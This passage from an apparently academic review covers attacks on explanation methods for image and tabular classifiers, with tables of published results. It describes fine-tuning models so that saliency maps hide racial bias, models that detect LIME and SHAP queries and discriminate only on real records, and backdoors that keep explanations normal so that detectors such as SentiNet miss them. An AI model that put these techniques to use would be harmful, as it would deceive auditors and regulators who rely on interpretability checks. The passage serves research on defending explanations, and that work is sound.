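The other half of the equivalence requires that patches which look alike to a person also get similar scores. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this without searching for a perturbation. They picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random, saved all training photographs of those species as JPEG files at 20% quality, and trained new ProtoPNets. People can barely see the difference, but the compression leaves small artefacts that, in this dataset, reveal whether a bird's species is one of the 100.

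The researchers then took a compressed test photograph that the model classified correctly, noted which prototype matched best, and fed in the uncompressed original. In their examples, that prototype's score dropped sharply. The whole ranking also changed, so the best-matching prototypes for one version were generally not the best for the other.

The accuracy figures show how much the models relied on the artefacts:

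| Encoder | Test photographs compressed like the training set | Original test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The models scored 2.6 to 4.7 points higher on the compressed test set than Hoffmann and colleagues' normal ProtoPNets scored on ordinary photographs, probably because the artefacts in the compressed images let the models rule out half the species.

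This differs from an input attack, because removing the artefacts often changed the prediction along with the explanation. The more serious problem occurs on the compressed photographs, where the prediction is right and the display looks convincing. A user sees one bird's head next to another and cannot tell that the compression contributed to the match. The compression works much like a backdoor trigger, except that nobody needs to plant it. A hospital could produce the same effect by accident if it scanned sick patients on one machine and healthy patients on another.

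The remedy had much smaller drawbacks here. Compressing each training image with a probability of 50%, whatever its species, brought accuracy to between 74.6% and 77.7% on both test sets and made the scores much less erratic, though it did not fully remove the problem. But developers can only randomise a cue they know about. Hoffmann and colleagues present their results as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They worry most about medical images, because few people could spot a mistake in a scan as easily as they can see that a stomach is not a head.

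### Changing only what lies outside the box

Both experiments changed the part of the picture that the network supposedly relied on. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, left that part untouched. They found the best-matching prototype for each test photograph and drew the box that a user would see, which encloses the top 10% of the heat map. They then used PGD to try to lower the prototype's score by changing only pixels outside the box. If the match depended only on the pixels inside the box, the score would not change.

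This can happen because every layer of ProtoPNet's encoder mixes in information from neighbouring positions. Each of the 49 positions in the latent grid corresponds roughly to one part of the photograph, but the vector at that position can depend on a much larger area, or even on the whole image.

Sacha and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with three later designs. TesNet measures similarity by projecting latent vectors onto the prototypes instead of computing distances, ProtoPool shares prototypes among classes, and ProtoTree arranges them in a decision tree. All four used ResNet-34 encoders and the CUB-200-2011 bird images. In the table, the change in the box is the share of the old and new boxes' combined area that lies in only one of them. The rank loss is how many more prototypes from other classes score higher than the attacked one. The arrows lead from the standard model to the version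 with the researchers' best remedy.

| Model | Change in the box | Fall in similarity | Rank loss | Accuracy, original photographs | Accuracy, altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% → 8.5% | 23.7% → 1.7% | 13.5 → 1.6 | 76.4% → 76.5% | 68.2% → 74.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% → 9.0% | 3.4% → 0.1% | 2.9 → 0.4 | 81.6% → 82.6% | 75.8% → 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% → 30.0% | 11.2% → 8.4% | 4.5 → 4.1 | 80.8% → 81.2% | 76.0% → 77.4% |
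| ProtoTree | 27.7% → 20.7% | 6.5% → 1.7% | 12.7 → 6.2 | 82.5% → 82.9% | 70.4% → 78.0% |

A standard ProtoPNet lost almost a quarter of its similarity score on average, although every pixel in the box stayed the same. This is a clear but limited failure of the display, because three quarters of the score remained even though the search could change each outside pixel by up to 0.4, against about 0.03 in the head-on-stomach experiment. The result was somewhat worse on photographs of cars, where similarity fell by 28.4% and the box changed by 35.3%. TesNet did best on birds by most measures. Sacha and colleagues found that TesNet stayed just as robust without its special training terms, so they attribute the difference to its similarity function.

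Their remedy passes each training image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region masked, and penalises differences between the two similarity maps. It also covers random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise. The double pass makes training about 40% slower, while the rectangles add almost no time. On the birds, the rectangles alone cut ProtoPNet's fall in similarity from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised its accuracy by about two points. On the cars, they made a difference only when combined with the double pass.

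The best remedies did not lower accuracy, whereas adversarial training lowered it by twenty points for Hoffmann and colleagues. But the two defences solve different problems. Making a match depend only on the pixels in the box does not stop anyone from changing those pixels. Someone who can add noise to a bird's stomach might still make it match a head, and the benchmark does not test for this.

### Boxes in the wrong place

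The display can highlight the wrong pixels even when the image is unchanged. In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested whether the highlighted pixels matter to the similarity score. They blacked out up to 2% of the image, choosing the pixels marked as most important in the display, and measured how much of the score remained. If the display is right, the score should drop quickly.

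For comparison, they also produced the highlight with Prototype Relevance Propagation (PRP), a variant of LRP that traces the similarity score back through the encoder to the pixels. A shorter version of the study, *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), adds a random map as a baseline. The numbers are the average share of the similarity score that remained on test photographs of birds, so lower is better:

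| Model | Standard display | PRP | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.98 |

ProtoPNet's display was clearly better than chance and somewhat worse than PRP. ProtoTree's was hardly better than chance. ProtoPNet's task was easier because its photographs were cropped to the bird, so even a poor guess would often land on something relevant.

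This seems to contradict the result of Sacha and colleagues, who could lower ProtoTree's similarity scores by only 6.5% by altering the image outside the box. The likely reason is that ProtoTree's matches depend on a larger area. Xu-Darme and colleagues had to delete about 7% of an image, chosen by PRP, before the score of a ProtoTree prototype fell below a fifth of its original value. For ProtoPNet with the same encoder, less than 2% was enough. A large box can therefore contain most of the relevant pixels even when the 2% of pixels with the highest heat-map values are the wrong ones.

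Such errors can make a model look worse than it is. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a patch as irrelevant if less than 5% of its highlighted pixels lay on the bird. By that measure, ProtoTree's own display made 35.4% of its prototypes and 51.9% of the matched patches in test photographs look irrelevant, which would lead a user to conclude that the model often identifies birds by branches and sky. With PRP, the figure was 0.5% for both. An imprecise display can also hide a real bias. In earlier work that the researchers cite, ProtoPNet's display did not show that a model had learned to recognise an artefact, such as a watermark, associated with one class.

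PRP improves the display, but it is itself a saliency method applied after training. Rudin claimed that prototype networks have an advantage because their explanations consist of the actual computations. That remains true of the scores, but the display that users look at now depends on a relative of LRP, and Dombrowski and colleagues could make LRP produce any map they chose. A prototype display based on PRP may well have the same weakness.

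### Scores for stability

*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) proposed two scores that a program can compute, because a few example pictures are a poor way to compare models. Both scores use the annotations in CUB-200-2011, which mark the position of 15 body parts, such as the breast or an eye, in every photograph. The program draws a 72-by-72-pixel box around the point where a prototype matches best and lists the body parts inside it.

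The consistency score, which is measured without added noise, is the share of prototypes whose box contains the same body part in at least 80% of the test photographs of their class. Only 15.1% to 31.6% of ProtoPNet's prototypes passed, depending on the encoder. The others might match a wing in one photograph and a foot in the next, so a user who learned to think of a prototype as "the head prototype" would often be wrong.

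The stability score measures how often the list of body parts stays exactly the same after the program adds random noise to the photograph. These are the results for ResNet-34 encoders:

| Model | Consistency | Stability under random noise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 21.6% | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 57.6% | 80.3% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9% | 57.0% | 81.1% |
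| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% | 82.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 70.6% | 72.1% | 84.0% |

The stability score is strict, since a box that shifts slightly and takes in one more body part counts as a failure. It also locates each match by stretching the similarity map over the photograph, a step that Xu-Darme and colleagues found imprecise, so some of the instability may come from the display and not from the model. Still, even the best model in the table had a different list of body parts in more than a quarter of cases. Models with better scores were mostly more accurate too, which contradicts the common belief that interpretability has to reduce accuracy. Huang and colleagues' own model gets its results partly by training the encoder's deep layers to keep the spatial structure of the early layers, where each position still depends on a small area.

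Later prototype networks are also scored on consistency and stability. In *OPAL*, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) fix the prototypes in advance as perpendicular directions in the latent space and train only the encoder to fit them. The prototypes compete for each position in the image, so that one position cannot strongly support several of them. On the bird photographs, OPAL ranks second among prototype methods on both scores, and its accuracy is 85.6%, against 84.2% for an ordinary network with the same encoder. The paper describes the patch with the highest activation as the exact evidence that the classifier used. This is true of the position in the latent grid, but OPAL locates the patch in the photograph by rescaling the coordinates, which ignores the wider area that the encoder mixed into that position.

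### Random noise and deliberate search

A high stability score under random noise is much weaker evidence than surviving a search, and a short calculation shows why. Let s be the similarity score of a prototype, and let gᵢ be the derivative of s with respect to the i-th of n pixel values. A small change δ alters the score by about g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ. An attacker with budget ε picks the sign of every δᵢ so that all the terms point the same way, which gives a total of

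ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|)

If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel, and the typical change is only

ε√(g₁² + … + gₙ²)

When all the derivatives are about the same size, the attacker's total is √n times larger. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the factor is about 388. If only 1% of the values matter to the prototype, the factor is still about 39. The calculation treats the network as linear near the photograph, which is only roughly true, but it explains how a model can be robust to noise that looks worse to a person than a successful attack.

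Random noise can therefore show that a prototype is unreliable, by making it jump to another body part, but not that it is reliable, because an untested perturbation might still move it. A failed search for such a perturbation is stronger evidence of reliability, but a better search might succeed, and only a certificate can rule that out.

Huang and colleagues also computed the stability score with PGD instead of random noise, and they report that the two sets of results agree. This probably means that the models rank similarly under both. Equally high scores would be surprising, given how easily Hoffmann and colleagues could move ProtoPNet's matches.

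Some newer benchmarks have nevertheless returned to using noise instead of searching for adversarial changes. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) adopts several of Sacha and colleagues' measures but perturbs the area outside the box with mild random noise. A separate test alters the whole image by slightly changing its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, blurring it, adding noise and compressing it at 90% JPEG quality, all at once. These tests are closer to what happens to a photograph in ordinary use, so they help estimate how often explanations fail when nobody is attacking. Anyone who expects an attacker still needs an adversarial search, and low values in the newer and older benchmarks don't mean the same thing, even where the formula is identical.

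### A prototype model for security

*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) uses "stability" in yet another sense. It presents XSEC, a prototype model for detecting malware, phishing sites and network attacks. The model's inputs are tables of features, such as the number of links on a page. For each prototype, XSEC learns a mask that selects a small group of features. It encodes the selected features, compares the result with the prototype using ProtoPNet's similarity formula, and classifies the input by the similarity scores. The explanation is a weighted sum of the masks for the predicted class's best-matching prototypes. XSEC's accuracy averaged 97.33% across five security datasets.

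XSEC has a perfect stability score of 1.0. Shreekumar and colleagues computed this score by explaining the same inputs twice with different random seeds and measuring the overlap between the two lists of the ten most important features. LIME scored between 0.12 and 0.56 and SHAP between 0.17 and 0.77, because both rely on random sampling. XSEC's stability helps analysts, who would otherwise get a different reason for the same alert each time. However, the score doesn't measure whether an attacker can manipulate an explanation by changing the input. Any method without a random step scores 1.0, including gradient maps and Integrated Gradients, and attackers have manipulated both.

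Two features of the design are more relevant to an attack. Shreekumar and colleagues limit the Lipschitz constant of the encoder, as Zheng and colleagues had recommended, so a small change in the input changes the encoded vector only slightly. The masks are also the same for every input. Each class has ten prototypes and the explanation uses the best three, so an attacker who keeps the predicted class the same can choose among at most 120 combinations of masks. The drawback is that every phishing site must be explained with the same small set of feature groups.

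The limit on the encoder only partly limits the scores. The similarity formula is so steep near an exact match that, in the earlier example, moving the encoded vector from a distance of 0 to 0.1 would halve the score. This may be enough to change which prototypes are among the best three. In an adaptive attack, an attacker who knows the defence would look for inputs whose third and fourth highest scores are close, and push the fourth above the third. An attack that targets only the label does not search for such inputs, so a model that withstands it may still give explanations that an attacker can change.

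## Experiments that alter the model to mislead post-hoc explanations

Someone who controls a model can change its parameters once and alter the explanations for every photograph it later classifies, whereas an attacker who alters inputs has to modify each photograph separately. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) describes a developer who discovers that a model for predicting incomes relies on race. Instead of removing the bias, the developer trains the model a little further, until its explanations stop showing race as important. A regulator who can measure the model's accuracy on test data but has never seen the original explanations notices nothing wrong.

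Heo and colleagues built such a model from a standard income dataset. LRP had given high scores to race and sex in the original model. After the extra training, the scores no longer revealed the bias, and the model's accuracy had barely changed.

Their main experiments used three networks that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. The extra training, or fine-tuning, minimises

L = L_C + λL_F

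where L_C is the ordinary classification error, L_F measures how far the explanations are from what the attacker wants, and λ sets the balance between them. The researchers tried four aims. They made the maps highlight the frame of every picture, hid the pixels that had originally scored highest, and moved the map's centre of mass. They also assembled pictures that contained both an elephant and a fire engine, and trained the network to swap the two maps, so that the explanation for "African elephant" highlighted the fire engine.

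The table gives the share of test images on which the explanation changed enough to count as a success. The researchers computed LRP at a late layer of each network.

| Aim | Method attacked | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight the frame | LRP | 87.5% | 83.2% | 26.6% |
| Highlight the frame | Grad-CAM | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| Hide the top pixels | LRP | 96.3% | 61.5% | 53.8% |
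| Hide the top pixels | Grad-CAM | 96.0% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Move the centre of mass | LRP | 99.9% | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Move the centre of mass | Grad-CAM | 81.0% | 67.3% | 72.7% |
| Swap two classes (elephant's map) | LRP | 94.5% | 34.0% | 0.0% |
| Swap two classes (elephant's map) | Grad-CAM | 1.0% | 76.0% | 4.0% |

Spoiling an explanation was clearly easier than replacing it with a particular false one. The exact success rates are less informative, because Heo and colleagues chose the thresholds for success themselves, and some DenseNet121 maps changed visibly without meeting them.

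The manipulation reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. The largest drop was in ResNet50, from 76.1% to 73.0%, which a customer could notice only by comparing the manipulated network with the original.

Heo and colleagues also report that an attack on one explanation method transfers to others, but their figures only partly support this. For the first three aims, they tested 36 combinations in which one method was attacked and a different one produced the map. The success rate exceeded 50% in ten of these, eight with attacks on LRP and two with attacks on Grad-CAM. A user who compared several methods would therefore have a fair chance of noticing a disagreement, at least if the attacker had targeted only one.

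The researchers tested whether fine-tuning had changed what the network relied on, which would make the new maps correct. They deleted pixels in order of importance and recorded how quickly the prediction worsened, using a DenseNet121 whose Grad-CAM maps they had manipulated to hide the top-ranked pixels. Deleting the pixels that the original map marked as important worsened the manipulated network's predictions almost exactly as much as the original network's. Deleting the pixels that the new map marked worsened them less than deleting random pixels did. The new map therefore no longer showed what the predictions depended on, whereas the truck's altered map was still faithful to the network.

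Two defenses failed: adding small random noise to the manipulated parameters did not restore the original maps, and a network with adversarial training could also be manipulated. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over many noisy copies of the input, was harder to manipulate. Its maps looked convincingly wrong only after the manipulation had reduced top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses) by about 10%.

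### Changing a model where there are no data

A network's explanations can change while its predictions stay the same, because real data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. A grid of random pixels, for example, almost never looks like a photograph. Training determines the model's output on photographs but leaves its output on other inputs largely unconstrained. A gradient map also depends on how the output would change if the input moved away from real data.

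The smallest example has two features, x₁ and x₂, that are equal in every record, such as readings from two identical thermometers. The models f = x₁ and g = x₂ then give the same output on all the data. The gradient of f is (1, 0), so its explanation credits only the first thermometer. The gradient of g is (0, 1), which credits only the second. For any number c, the model

x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂)

also agrees with both of them, because the bracket is zero on all the data. Its gradient is (1 + c, −c), so whoever picks c can make either feature look as important as they like. The data fix only the sum of the two derivatives, which is 1. That sum says how fast the output rises when both readings rise together, and no other change ever occurs.

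In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) assumed that the data lie on a d-dimensional surface inside a D-dimensional input space. They proved that, for any model and any target map, a second model exists that gives the same output everywhere on the surface and has a gradient map close to the target. The mean squared difference between the two maps is at most d/D, with the maps scaled so that no entry is larger than 0.5.

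At each point of the surface, the attacker can freely choose the derivatives in the D − d directions that lead off it, but must leave the d derivatives along the surface unchanged. Each of those d derivatives can be wrong by at most 1, so the average squared error over all D directions is at most d/D. For example, a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If such pictures varied in only 30 independent ways, the bound would be about 0.01.

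The theorem covers the gradient map, the gradient multiplied by the input, and one version of LRP. It shows that the second model exists, but not that ordinary training can find it. Real data also probably lie near such a surface rather than exactly on it.

Anders and colleagues illustrate the argument with a bank that scores loan applicants by

0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income

where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The gradient exposes the discrimination immediately. The bank then adds a third feature, the tax paid, which is always 0.4 times the income, and adds this term to the score:

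1000 × (0.4 × income − tax)

The term in brackets is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the derivative is now 400.1 for income and −1000 for tax, compared with 0.9 for gender, so only the applicant's finances appear to matter in the explanation. For a woman with an income of 1, the gradient multiplied by the input gives −0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −400 for tax. An alert reader might question why the income and tax scores are so large and almost cancel.

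The derivatives in this explanation are correct, since the bank's formula multiplies income by 400.1. But they are useless to a woman who wants to know why a man with the same income got the loan, because the only reason is gender, which has a small score in the explanation.

In the neural network experiments, the researchers trained a copy of each network to give the same outputs as the original while producing a map in the shape of the number 42. They used small pictures of digits, clothes, animals and vehicles. On test images, the copies' maps reached a structural similarity of about 0.8 with the target, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. This is a much smaller loss than in most of Heo and colleagues' experiments, although the pictures were also much simpler. A single manipulated network produced the 42 under the gradient map, the gradient multiplied by the input and Integrated Gradients,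 so comparing these three methods would not have revealed the manipulation.

### Keeping only what the data determine

The proof also suggests that we can repair the explanation by removing the directions that lead off the data, if those are the only ones the attacker controls. Anders and colleagues project the gradient onto the surface, which keeps only the part that points along it. In the thermometer example, the data vary only in the direction (1, 1). Projecting (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1 + c, −c) onto that direction always gives (½, ½), so c no longer has any effect. In the bank example, the honest and disguised formulas both give roughly 0.9 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for tax after projection, so the discrimination is visible again.

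Nobody knows the surface on which photographs lie, so the researchers had to estimate it. For digits and clothes, they fitted a flat plane through each picture and its nearest neighbours in the training set. The pictures of animals and vehicles differed too much from each other for this, so the researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures, and derived the surface from it. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. The projected maps of the original and manipulated networks looked alike. When the researchers attacked the projected maps directly, they could change them much less than ordinary maps. They expect the method to be difficult and to require a lot of computation for collections like ImageNet.

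More fundamentally, the projected explanation can't show which of two interchangeable features a model uses. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, it gives (½, ½) for f = x₁, even though f ignores x₂. If the law allowed a bank to use x₁ but not x₂, the projection wouldn't show whether the bank had complied. It would correctly reflect, however, that the choice made no difference to any applicant in the data.

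### Models that treat artificial queries differently

LIME and SHAP don't compute gradients, but the artificial inputs they use to query a model also tend to be unlike real data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) plotted real criminal records together with LIME's altered copies and found that the two groups were easy to tell apart. A dishonest supplier can therefore deliver a model that discriminates only when a record looks real. The explanation then describes the model's unbiased behaviour on artificial records instead of how it treats real people.

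Slack and colleagues tested this on three data sets: COMPAS records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, crime data for 1,994 American communities, and records of 1,000 German loan applicants. The model used only race (or only gender, for the loans) on real records and one harmless feature on artificial ones.

| Data | Sensitive feature displaced from the top, LIME | Sensitive feature displaced from the top, SHAP | Decisions same as the biased model, LIME version | Decisions same as the biased model, SHAP version |
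|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loans | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

The deception worked almost perfectly against LIME. In one published example, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0.0, and the harmless feature received a coefficient of 0.42.

The attack on SHAP worked less well, because the disguised model no longer made all the biased decisions. On the crime data, it changed a quarter of them. This is probably because SHAP's artificial records keep some of the original values, so the model more often misclassifies a real record as artificial and applies the innocent behaviour to it. SHAP was also harder to mislead when the innocent behaviour depended on two harmless features. The sensitive feature then dropped from first place in the ranking in only 67% of cases on COMPAS and 71% on the crime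 data. SHAP scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so they are spread over several features and no harmless one stands out.

The deception works better when the model recognises queries more reliably. Slack and colleagues measured this reliability by the F1 score, which combines the share of queries the model caught with the share of inputs it flagged as queries that really were queries. A score of 1 means perfect recognition. LIME's explanations stayed accurate until the F1 score reached about 0.8, then failed almost completely. SHAP's explanations began to become less accurate at about 0.45, but race disappeared from them only when recognition was very accurate. A model built to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP, while models built to mislead SHAP had mixed success against LIME.

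These models were as biased as possible. On real records, the COMPAS version labelled every African-American defendant, and no one else, high-risk. Anyone who counted its decisions by race would have found the bias without an explanation method. The experiment shows that LIME and SHAP can miss even the most extreme discrimination. It does not show that a supplier could hide that discrimination from someone who has the model's decisions.

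### Attempts to repair LIME and SHAP

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results and then tried to combine LIME and SHAP. LIME fails late but abruptly, while SHAP fails early but gradually, so they hoped a combination would fail late and gradually. Their combination multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. By their measure, its accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the F1 score for recognising queries reached about 0.75, then declined slowly.

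This is weak evidence that SHLIME resists manipulation. When Chauhan and colleagues repeated the experiment with LIME, it also started to fail at an F1 score of about 0.75, so SHLIME's advantage is mostly that it declines more slowly. The models they tested had learned to recognise the queries of LIME or of SHAP, and nobody had built one to mislead SHLIME. They say that a fair comparison would need such a model, and they left open whether SHLIME explains ordinary models well.

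Multiplying the scores is also an odd choice, because if an attacker gets either method to give race a score of zero, the product is zero whatever the other method's score. Chauhan and colleagues preferred multiplication to an average partly because they assume SHAP scores lie between 0 and 1, but a feature that lowers the output has a negative SHAP score.

Changing the queries addresses the cause more directly. Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, mention a proposal by Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja to sample artificial records that resemble the original data more closely. If the model can't tell queries from real records, it can't treat them differently. But realistic queries are hard to produce for records whose features depend strongly on each other, and the method has to know the data well. In 2026, Shreekumar and colleagues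 still listed this weakness of LIME and SHAP when arguing for a security model with built-in explanations.

### Backdoors that control the explanation

A manipulated model of the kinds described so far gives misleading explanations all the time, so a suspicious user can study it at leisure. A backdoor leaves the explanations normal until the trigger appears. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, planted such backdoors in a small image network that classified CIFAR-10 pictures with an accuracy of 91.9%. They attacked the gradient map, Grad-CAM and a method that combines LRP with the feature maps used by Grad-CAM. Their backdoors had three aims:

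| Aim | What the trigger does | Accuracy without the trigger | Outcome with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the explanation only | the map shows a square | 90.9% to 91.8% | accuracy of 81.6% to 89.3% |
| Red herring | the class changes and the map points elsewhere | 91.0% to 92.0% | at least 99.6% of pictures get the attacker's class |
| Full disguise | the class changes and the map stays as it was | 90.9% to 91.9% | at least 99.8% of pictures get the attacker's class |

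Changing only the explanation was the easiest of the three to notice, because the trigger also made the network less accurate. The gradient map was the hardest to control. It consists of scattered bright points, and the researchers had trouble making it highlight a large continuous area.

The full disguise matters because some defences use explanations to look for backdoors. In an ordinary backdoor the trigger causes the prediction, so a saliency map tends to highlight it. A defence called SentiNet uses Grad-CAM to find the suspicious region, cuts it out and pastes it onto other pictures to see whether their predicted class changes. Noppel and colleagues trained a classifier on SentiNet's measurements to separate pictures with and without a trigger. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right at least 97% of the time for an ordinary backdoor but at most 66.4% for the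 disguised one, because Grad-CAM no longer highlighted the trigger and SentiNet cut out the wrong part of the picture.

In the other practical test, the researchers attacked a detector of malicious Android apps, using almost 130,000 apps. They chose a red herring over a full disguise because an analyst would not believe that an app was harmless if the explanation listed signs of malware. When the trigger was present, the detector classified every malicious app as harmless, and the top ten features in the explanation were almost always the ten harmless ones the researchers had chosen.

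Without the trigger, the detector's F1 score hardly changed, from 0.679 to 0.672, but the two measures it combines changed more. The manipulated detector caught 81% of the malware, up from 70%, while only 57% of its alarms were correct, down from 66%. A customer who had the original figures could have noticed the difference.

Backdoors aimed at one explanation method mostly failed to control the others. Noppel and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several methods to agree, but add that an attacker could include all of those methods in the training, which they did not try. This looks feasible, at least for closely related methods, because the explanations of the single network above showed a 42 under three gradient methods. Noppel and colleagues also found that their backdoors changed the network's parameters more than ordinary backdoors do, which might help to detect them.

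These attacks assume that the attacker controls the training. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, has since split the work between two simpler attacks. Poisoned training data plant the backdoor that changes the prediction, and a small perturbation of each input later corrects the explanation. The attacker needs access to the training data and the inputs but doesn't have to run the training. Researchers have also planted backdoors in prototype networks.

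### A defence that needs no retraining

Kadir and colleagues investigated where in the network such a backdoor is located. They compared 36 manipulated networks with the originals, layer by layer, and found that part of the change was in batch normalisation. This common component rescales the signals inside a network to a standard average and spread, then multiplies and shifts them by amounts learned in training. Their defence discards the learned amounts and recalculates the average and spread from the images the network is currently processing, and it requires no training.

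On CIFAR-10, the defence worked well for Grad-CAM and the related method. Before it was applied, the trigger made the network assign every picture to the attacker's class. Afterwards, the trigger did so for at most 1% of them, and the network correctly classified between 83% and 89% of the pictures with triggers. The explanations also became similar to those of the original network again. Smoothing the network's activation function, an earlier proposal for making explanations robust, did not stop the attacks.

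The results for the gradient map were much worse. In a test with traffic signs, a disguised backdoor still succeeded on 57% of the signs, and the network recognised only 25% of them. In another test, where the backdoor was meant to change only the explanation, the defence reduced accuracy on signs with the trigger from 80% to 10%. Some gradient maps of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures also moved further from the original under the defence. Kadir and colleagues blame the instability of the gradient method itself.

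The defence works best when the network processes more than five images at once. It also requires batch normalisation, and in tests by Kadir and colleagues, backdoors in networks without it succeeded every time. They argue that an attacker who merely fine-tunes somebody else's network can't easily remove batch normalisation, because accuracy on ordinary images would fall. The defence is therefore more useful against someone who tampers with a shared model than against a dishonest supplier, who could design the whole network without batch normalisation.

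### Pictures of what a single unit detects

Researchers also explain networks by examining what each internal unit responds to. In feature visualisation, they look at the pictures that activate a unit most strongly. They either choose these from a data set or generate them by adjusting the pixels of an artificial picture to maximise the activation.

Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, manipulated the pictures chosen from a data set. They fine-tuned AlexNet to replace the top pictures for every unit in a layer, and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. In another attack, they filled the top ranks of many units with pictures of goldfish. The rest of each unit's ranking often changed little, so a user who looked only at the top pictures would misjudge a unit that still behaved much as before.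 Layers near the input, which detect edges and colours, were harder to manipulate.

They also used the technique for fairwashing. They took 200 units related to people and trained the network so that these units responded more equally to men and women, while preserving its outputs. In one printed example, the gender balance of the top 30 pictures almost doubled. The network's actual bias hardly changed. It correctly recognised baseball players of one gender more often than those of the other, by 76.9 percentage points before the manipulation and 73.1 points after.

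The artificial pictures for the same units changed very little under these attacks, so they could have exposed the manipulation. But artificial pictures can also be manipulated. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) summarises a 2023 attack by Geirhos and colleagues that adds weights to a network. These weights have no effect on natural pictures but redirect the search for an artificial one. The off-data argument applies here too, since the search starts and ends outside the data. The 2024 study then changed both kinds of picture at once, while reducing accuracy by less than one percentage point.

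It also tested circuits, small parts of a network that reproduce the behaviour of one unit. A program finds them by scoring how much each connection contributes to the unit and removing those that contribute least. The attack on the pictures left the circuits mostly intact, and keeping only 30% of the connections brought back the unit's original artificial picture. A user who checked the circuit would probably have noticed the attack.

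The researchers therefore attacked the circuits directly. They trained the network to lower the scores of the connections that had ranked highest, while preserving the unit's behaviour and the network's accuracy. The program then found a different circuit for the same unit that looked about as plausible as the old one. But they manipulated these circuits one at a time, and had less success when trying to change several at once without losing accuracy. Deceiving someone who can choose which units to inspect would be harder than changing one circuit chosen in advance.

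## Experiments that alter the prototypes or plant a backdoor in a prototype network

A prototype network stores part of its explanation inside the model, so anyone who controls the model can edit the explanation. Baniecki and Biecek did this to ProtoViT, a prototype network that uses a vision transformer as its encoder. They trained it to recognise the 200 species in the CUB-200-2011 bird photographs, then replaced its prototypes with pieces of car photographs. The best version still labelled 85.7% of the test photographs correctly. In another version, the main evidence that a bird was a least auklet was its eye's similarity to a car headlight, which scored 3.23 out of a possible 4.

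### Projecting prototypes onto cars

A ProtoViT prototype consists of up to four vectors, each describing a small patch. The similarity score adds up the cosines of the angles between these vectors and the best-matching patches of the input, so it runs from −4 to 4. As in ProtoPNet, training includes a projection step that replaces each prototype with the closest match from a training image. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023), which presents another prototype network, calls this step arguably the most important stage of training, because it ties the prototypes to pixels that people can understand. But projection only finds the nearest vector, so it works equally well on pictures of something else.

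Baniecki and Biecek tried two ways of using car photographs as prototypes in a bird classifier. The simpler way was to train ProtoViT as usual but give it car photographs at the projection stage. Because ProtoViT searches only among images of the prototype's own class, they first assigned each car photograph to a random bird species. The other way, their actual attack, starts from a trained bird model. The attacker replaces each prototype with the most similar patches from the whole car collection, whatever their class, and then retrains the last layer to suit the new prototypes.

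They repeated both procedures with 2,044 photographs of birds that don't appear in CUB-200-2011, such as vultures and king penguins. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test photographs, averaged over five runs.

| Encoder | Original prototypes | Unfamiliar birds, used in training | Unfamiliar birds, after the attack | Cars, used in training | Cars, after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
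| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.6% | 79.7% | 68.6% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.7% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 82.7% | 85.6% | 74.5% | 85.7% |

The attack with cars lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points for CaiT, 2.5 for DeiT-Small and 6.7 for DeiT-Tiny. ProtoViT's published accuracy for CaiT was 85.8%, so a customer who compared the manipulated model with that figure would find nothing wrong.

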